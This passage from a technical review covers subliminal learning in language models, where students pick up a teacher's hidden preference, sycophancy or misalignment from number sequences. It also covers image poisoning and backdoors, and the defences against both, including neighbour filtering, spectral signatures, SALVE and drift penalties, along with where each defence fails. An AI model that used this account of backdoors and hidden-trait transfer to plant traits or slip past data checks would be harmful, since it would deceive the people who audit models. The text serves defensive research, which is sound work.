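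Their students also differed widely. After training on number sequences from biased teachers, the average probability that students gave to the teacher's favoured animal fell by 0.2 percentage points in the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, but rose by 3.4 points in the 3-billion version and 9.1 in the 7-billion version. This increase with model size disappeared when the students learned from worked solutions to mathematics problems, where the probability rose by 1.1, 1.0 and 0.3 points respectively. That weakens one possible explanation for the pattern, that larger models have more tendencies to draw on.

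The mathematics experiment also indicates that students can learn the visible task without most of the hidden trait. Students of biased teachers solved 23.0 percentage points more problems than before, on average over five models, and the probability of the teacher's animal rose by 3.3 points. Yanagisawa and colleagues then added a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions, strongest early in training. With the penalty, the animal's probability rose by only 0.9 points, while the gain in mathematics was still 22.2 points.

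Hu and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a trait's failure to transfer is always due to a weak tendency. Their two Llama models hardly changed after ordinary fine-tuning on a teacher's numbers, yet the researchers could still recover the teacher's preference from the same data. The Llama models did acquire the preference when the researchers added 16 random tokens to the system prompt during both training and testing, and also when they instead trained only the table of token embeddings. Hu and colleagues conclude that the usual LoRA set-up makes it hard for a student to learn something equivalent to a new system prompt. If so, experiments that use this set-up underestimate what a student can learn from the numbers.

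Some evidence suggests that language models can also learn more than a preference. Dubiński and colleagues' students became much better at counting letters, but a steering vector alone accounted for much of the improvement, so the students may already have had part of the ability. Behrens and Zdeborová's GPT-2 students are clearer evidence that models can learn new information, because no existing tendency could have helped them classify random sequences that only their teacher had memorised. However, they learned from soft labels, not ordinary text.

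Pre-training seems to explain more of this contrast than the difference between images and text. For instance, even one random photograph per class was enough to train a fairly accurate ImageNet classifier on DINO-v2's frozen features, because DINO-v2 had already learned most of what the classifier needed. A closer match to the experiments with relabelled images would be to train a language model from random weights on text whose visible content is wrong or irrelevant. The subliminal learning experiments all start from models that can already write.

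## Finding the signal: tests on single examples and tests on whole datasets

To find out what a dataset will teach, one can examine each example by itself, how a model represents or learns from the examples, or how a model behaves after training on them. Tests that use a model's representations usually compare an example with the rest of the dataset, so they can find patterns that no single example shows. The table lists what each approach can catch in principle.

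| Dataset | Example by itself | Examples as a model sees them | Model after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelled images | Yes, the labels look wrong | Depends on the network | Yes, through accuracy on ordinary images |
| Distilled images | Often, since many look unnatural | Yes, trained networks recognise their classes | Yes, through accuracy on ordinary images |
| Targeted poisons | Rarely | Yes, if they lie among images of another class | Only by trying the target image |
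| Poisons against a whole classifier | Rarely | Only with trusted clean images to compare | Yes, accuracy collapses |
| Backdoors | Only if the trigger or a wrong label is visible | Yes, if the poisoned images form a separate group | Only by trying the trigger |
| Number sequences with a hidden trait | No | Yes, with the right base model | Yes, by asking about the trait |
| Selected preference pairs | No | Yes, often with other models too | Yes, by asking about the trait |

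Two entries in the middle column are inferences from how the images work. An ordinary network places an altered image of a dog labelled "frog" among the frogs, so the label seems to fit, while a robust network still places it among the dogs. If an attacker has altered a whole training set, an image's neighbours have changed in the same way and mostly share its label, so no image stands out unless there are clean images to compare it with.

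### Comparing each image with its neighbours

A poison made by feature collision looks like a frog but lies near an aeroplane in feature space. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, used this mismatch to filter training data:

1. Compute the features of every training image with a network trained on clean data.
2. For each image, find the k closest images in feature space.
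3. Remove the image if its label is not the most common one among those neighbours.
4. Train on the remaining images.

Suppose five poisoned frogs surround an aeroplane. Each frog has at most four other poisons among its 11 nearest neighbours, so at least seven of the neighbours are clean images, most of them aeroplanes. The most common label among the neighbours is "aeroplane", so the filter removes the frog. The table compares this method with a simpler one that removes the images furthest from the average of their class. It covers only attacks that had succeeded without a defence.

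| Attack and filter | Poisons removed | Clean images removed | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision, neighbours | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 100% |
| Feature collision, distance from average | 395 of 800 | 1.0% | 50% |
| Convex polytope, neighbours | 510 of 510 | 4.3% | 100% |
| Convex polytope, distance from average | 509 of 510 | 9.1% | 99% |

Most of the images the neighbour filter removed were harmless. In the feature-collision test it discarded about 300 clean images for every 50 poisons, and in the polytope test about 21 for every 5. Removing them hardly affected accuracy, which was 93.9% in the polytope test, compared with 85.2% for adversarial training.

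The defender has to choose k, but does not need to know the target or the exact number of poisons. If k is too small, a tight group of poisons can outvote the clean images around it. If k is too large, the vote includes images from other classes and the filter removes too much clean data. Peri and colleagues recommend a value between one and two times the size of the largest class. The filter became less reliable when the target's class had fewer than about 70% as many images as the others. Duplicating that class's images before filtering restored almost perfect protection.

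The method assumes that the poisons lie among images of another class, and Peri and colleagues warn that it may work less well when they don't. MetaPoison's poisons did not do so in the fine-tuning attack described earlier, so these results give little evidence of how well the method would work against attacks of that kind.

### Looking for a separate group within a class

Other defences look within each class for a distinct group of poisoned images. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) studied backdoors with wrong labels, such as images of aeroplanes given one grey pixel and labelled "bird". The class "bird" then contains real birds and marked aeroplanes. A network trained on this data learns to rely on the grey pixel because the pixel predicts the label so well, and this separates the two groups in feature space.

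The method takes each class in turn, subtracts the average features of the class, and finds the direction v in which the remaining features vary most. Each image x then gets the score

((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

where R(x) are its features and R̄ is the class average. The defender removes the images with the highest scores and trains a new network from random weights.

The direction v tends to point towards the poisons because a small group far from the rest adds a lot of variance. Suppose 5% of a class is poisoned, and the features within each group have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. If the averages of the two groups are 11 apart, the gap adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 11², or about 5.7, to a variance of 1. Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate the two groups almost completely if the squared distance between their averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share and σ²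 is the largest variance within either group. For ε = 0.05 and σ = 1, that is a distance of about 11.

In tests on eight attacks that each added 250 poisoned images to one CIFAR-10 class, the method removed all of the poisons in four cases and left 57 in the worst. Even in that case, the share of marked test images that received the attacker's label fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. The same calculation on raw pixels did not detect the poisons, so the test needs a network's learned features.

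The defender must supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, and the method removes one and a half times that many images from every class. With a limit of 250, it removes 3,750 images from the ten classes, of which at least 3,500 are clean. Even so, accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 92% to 93%.

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) starts from a similar idea, that a poisoned network gives real birds and marked aeroplanes the same label for different reasons, and that the activations in its last hidden layer differ as a result. The method reduces these activations to fewer dimensions and sorts each class into two clusters. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that the method produces two clusters even when the data is clean, so the defender needs another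 rule for deciding whether a cluster is suspicious. The overview also reports that the clusters do not separate well for a single-pixel backdoor on CIFAR-10.

Researchers still use spectral scores. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies them to models of program code, and *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses them to flag images whose features line up unusually well with the main direction of variation.

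### Backdoors and natural features

A separate group within a class can arise without an attacker. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that a backdoor trigger is a feature like any other, and that no one can distinguish it from a natural one without further assumptions. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of ImageNet's cats without changing the labels. Networks trained on these images tended to classify other things with hats as cats. But photographs of cats in hats are plausible, so there is no obvious reason for a detector to reject them.

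Some triggers exist even when nobody has tampered with the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and adding antlers to a CIFAR-10 picture makes the label "deer" more likely. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found small patches that work as triggers in networks trained on clean data.

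Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence depends on an assumption about the data or the attack. Spectral signatures and activation clustering assume that poisoned and clean images separate in feature space. Others assume that the trigger is small, or that training on poisoned images does not help a network classify clean ones.

Their own method assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. If g(k) is a network's average output on images with a feature after training on k other images that have it, the strength of the feature is

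g(k + 1) − g(k)

A feature's strength is how much one more image containing it changes the result. An attacker needs a strong trigger, and any stronger natural feature would itself make a better trigger.

To find the strongest feature without knowing what it looks like, they trained 100,000 networks, each on a random part of CIFAR-10, usually half. They used the results to estimate how much each training image affects the output on every other image. This is a much larger version of the removal test that Yang and colleagues ran on distilled images. They then searched for groups of images that strongly support one another, and removed the 10% of images that appeared in these groups most often (20% in one test).

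The table shows accuracy on test images with the trigger, for four of the eight attacks. On test images without the trigger, the undefended networks were about 87% accurate. Inverse self-paced learning is the defence based on the assumption that training on poisoned images does not improve accuracy on clean ones.

| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Inverse self-paced learning | Strongest feature |
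|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, 1.5% poisoned | 19.9% | 19.7% | 31.0% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| Wrong labels, 5% poisoned | 10.7% | 10.8% | 13.3% | 85.2% | 83.7% |
| Correct labels, 5% poisoned | 41.9% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Correct labels, 10% poisoned, weaker attack | 52.1% | 56.8% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

The strongest-feature method was the only one that worked in all eight tests, although inverse self-paced learning did slightly better in six of them. It lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. When 1.5% of the data is poisoned, at least 85% of the images it removes are clean. Training 100,000 networks also takes far too much computation for routine use with large models.

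Spectral signatures did much worse against attacks that used wrong labels in Khaddaj and colleagues' tests than in Tran and colleagues' own. Khaddaj and colleagues used a different network and wrote their own version of the method. Their attacks also used 750 images (1.5% of CIFAR-10), while Tran and colleagues had added 250 or 500. A defence that works well against one attack may therefore fail against another that looks similar.

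### Gradients on a language model's training data

Number sequences have no class labels for neighbours to vote on, but a defender can calculate which way they would push a model. Hadley and Gultepe ran the original model on numbers from a teacher and computed the average gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at one layer:

ḡ = E[∇ₕL(x)]

They then measured the cosine similarity between this gradient and the steering vectors for different animals. When the teacher's preference came from a steering vector, the gradient in Gemma clearly aligned with the vector for the preferred animal. The alignment was weaker in Llama.

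Average activations on the same numbers showed no match in either model. The signal may have been visible only in the gradients because they reflect how a model would have to change to predict the numbers better, whereas activations reflect how it represents the numbers it reads.

The test found nothing useful when the teacher's preference came from a system prompt, as it does in most subliminal learning experiments. It also requires the original model and a list of candidate vectors. Hadley and Gultepe acknowledge that they probably would not have identified the animals without having the right vectors beforehand. They report similarities but give no rule for raising an alarm, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

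### Putting a dataset's effect into words

Hu and colleagues developed a method, SALVE, that needs no list of candidates. It looks for a system prompt that would make the original model produce the dataset, in three steps:

1. Keep the model's weights fixed and put 128 adjustable embeddings in place of its system prompt. Use gradient descent to find the embeddings that best predict the training responses.
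2. Ask the model to repeat its system prompt, which turns the embeddings into readable sentences.
3. Build up a full prompt one sentence at a time. In each round, extend the four best prompts in 16 ways each, score all 64 on 256 training examples, and keep the best four.

If a teacher with prompt s* wrote the data, the expected loss of the original model with another prompt s is

constant + E[KL(P(· | x, s*) ‖ P(· | x, s))]

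where x is a request and KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are. KL is never negative and equals zero when the distributions are the same, so no prompt can fit better than the teacher's own. This holds exactly only for unlimited, unfiltered data, and the search finds only an approximate answer.

Hu and colleagues tested SALVE on number sequences from Qwen teachers prompted to favor cats, dogs, eagles or owls. SALVE identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, each of which took about an hour and a half on one graphics processor. A model given the prompts SALVE recovered chose that animal 88% of the time, compared with 98% with the teachers' real prompts and 4% with an empty prompt. As a baseline, GPT-5.4-mini proposed prompts using examples from the data and the scores of its earlier attempts. It did not name the animal in any of 20 runs.

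SALVE also works on the preference pairs that logit-linear selection picks out. Hu and colleagues had one language model read each recovered prompt and predict five changes in behaviour. A second model judged whether any prediction matched the hidden trait. For almost every student model, at least one of three runs clearly revealed the sycophancy or misalignment. Prompts recovered from random pairs almost never did.

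That control is encouraging, but it checks only for false reports of two traits. The recovered prompts can contain invented details; one that revealed sycophancy also included a remark about carbohydrates. Every dataset with a hidden effect in these tests had been built to have one. If a dataset is more varied, a single prompt may describe only its strongest effect. Even when the description is correct, a student may not acquire the trait, as the Llama students in the previous section showed.

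### Testing the trained model and limiting what it learns

A test after training measures the behaviour itself, but only if the tester asks the right question under the right conditions. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, the trait mostly appeared only when the system prompt matched the one used in training. Popular animals can easily cause false alarms if there is no control student, because their probabilities fluctuate most even on neutral data. Yanagisawa and colleagues found that some traits rose during training and fell again before the end, which a single final test would miss.

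Liu and colleagues monitor one known trait throughout training. They record the model's log-probabilities for a fixed set of answers and combine the changes since the start into a single number, the drift δ. Their defence adds a penalty to the loss when the drift leaves a permitted range:

λ[max(0, δ − τ_high)² + max(0, τ_low − δ)²]

For example, if the range is −0.2 to 0.2, a drift of 0.1 adds no penalty and a drift of 0.5 adds a penalty of 0.09λ. The table shows how often students displayed the trait and how the defence changed their accuracy on the number sequences.

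| Model and trait | Before training | Ordinary training | With the penalty | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, owls | 1.1% | 30.7% | 1.7% | −0.1 |
| Qwen, dogs | 10.3% | 28.9% | 13.6% | −0.1 |
| Qwen, malicious answers | 0.0% | 29.5% | 6.4% | 0.0 |
| Llama, owls | 1.0% | 17.8% | 0.6% | −4.3 |

Results of ordinary training varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 15.7 percentage points for owls in Qwen. Drift can also rise without a visible change in behaviour. Llama students of a teacher with a preference for tigers drifted clearly towards tigers but named them in only 0.8% of answers. An alarm based on drift alone would have flagged these students. The defence covers only traits that someone has thought to specify.

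Yanagisawa and colleagues penalize the model for departing from the original model's predictions, which doesn't require knowing the trait. The penalty stays at full strength for the first pass through the data and then declines to zero. It reduced the gain in mathematics only slightly on average, but Llama's gain fell from 34.8 to 27.5 points. Rewording the prompts still let traits through in many cases. Freezing layers reduced the traits only partly, and freezing more layers lowered accuracy further.

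The timing of the penalty matters. In one experiment, researchers trained a small Qwen model on mathematics solutions written in French, then questioned it in English. The French was obvious in the training data, so the experiment tests the defence, not whether anyone can detect the trait.

| Training | Answers in French | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% | 29.3% |
| Ordinary | 74.6% | 59.1% |
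| Penalty declining after the first pass | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| Penalty in the first pass only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| Penalty in the last pass only | 39.1% | 42.0% |

Liu and colleagues found that a penalty of this general type reduced accuracy more. When it reduced malicious answers in Qwen as much as their own method did, accuracy on the number sequences fell by about 12 points. The two groups used different tasks and traits, and Yanagisawa and colleagues could not reliably produce misaligned students, so their results do not show whether early penalties would prevent misalignment with a smaller loss of accuracy.
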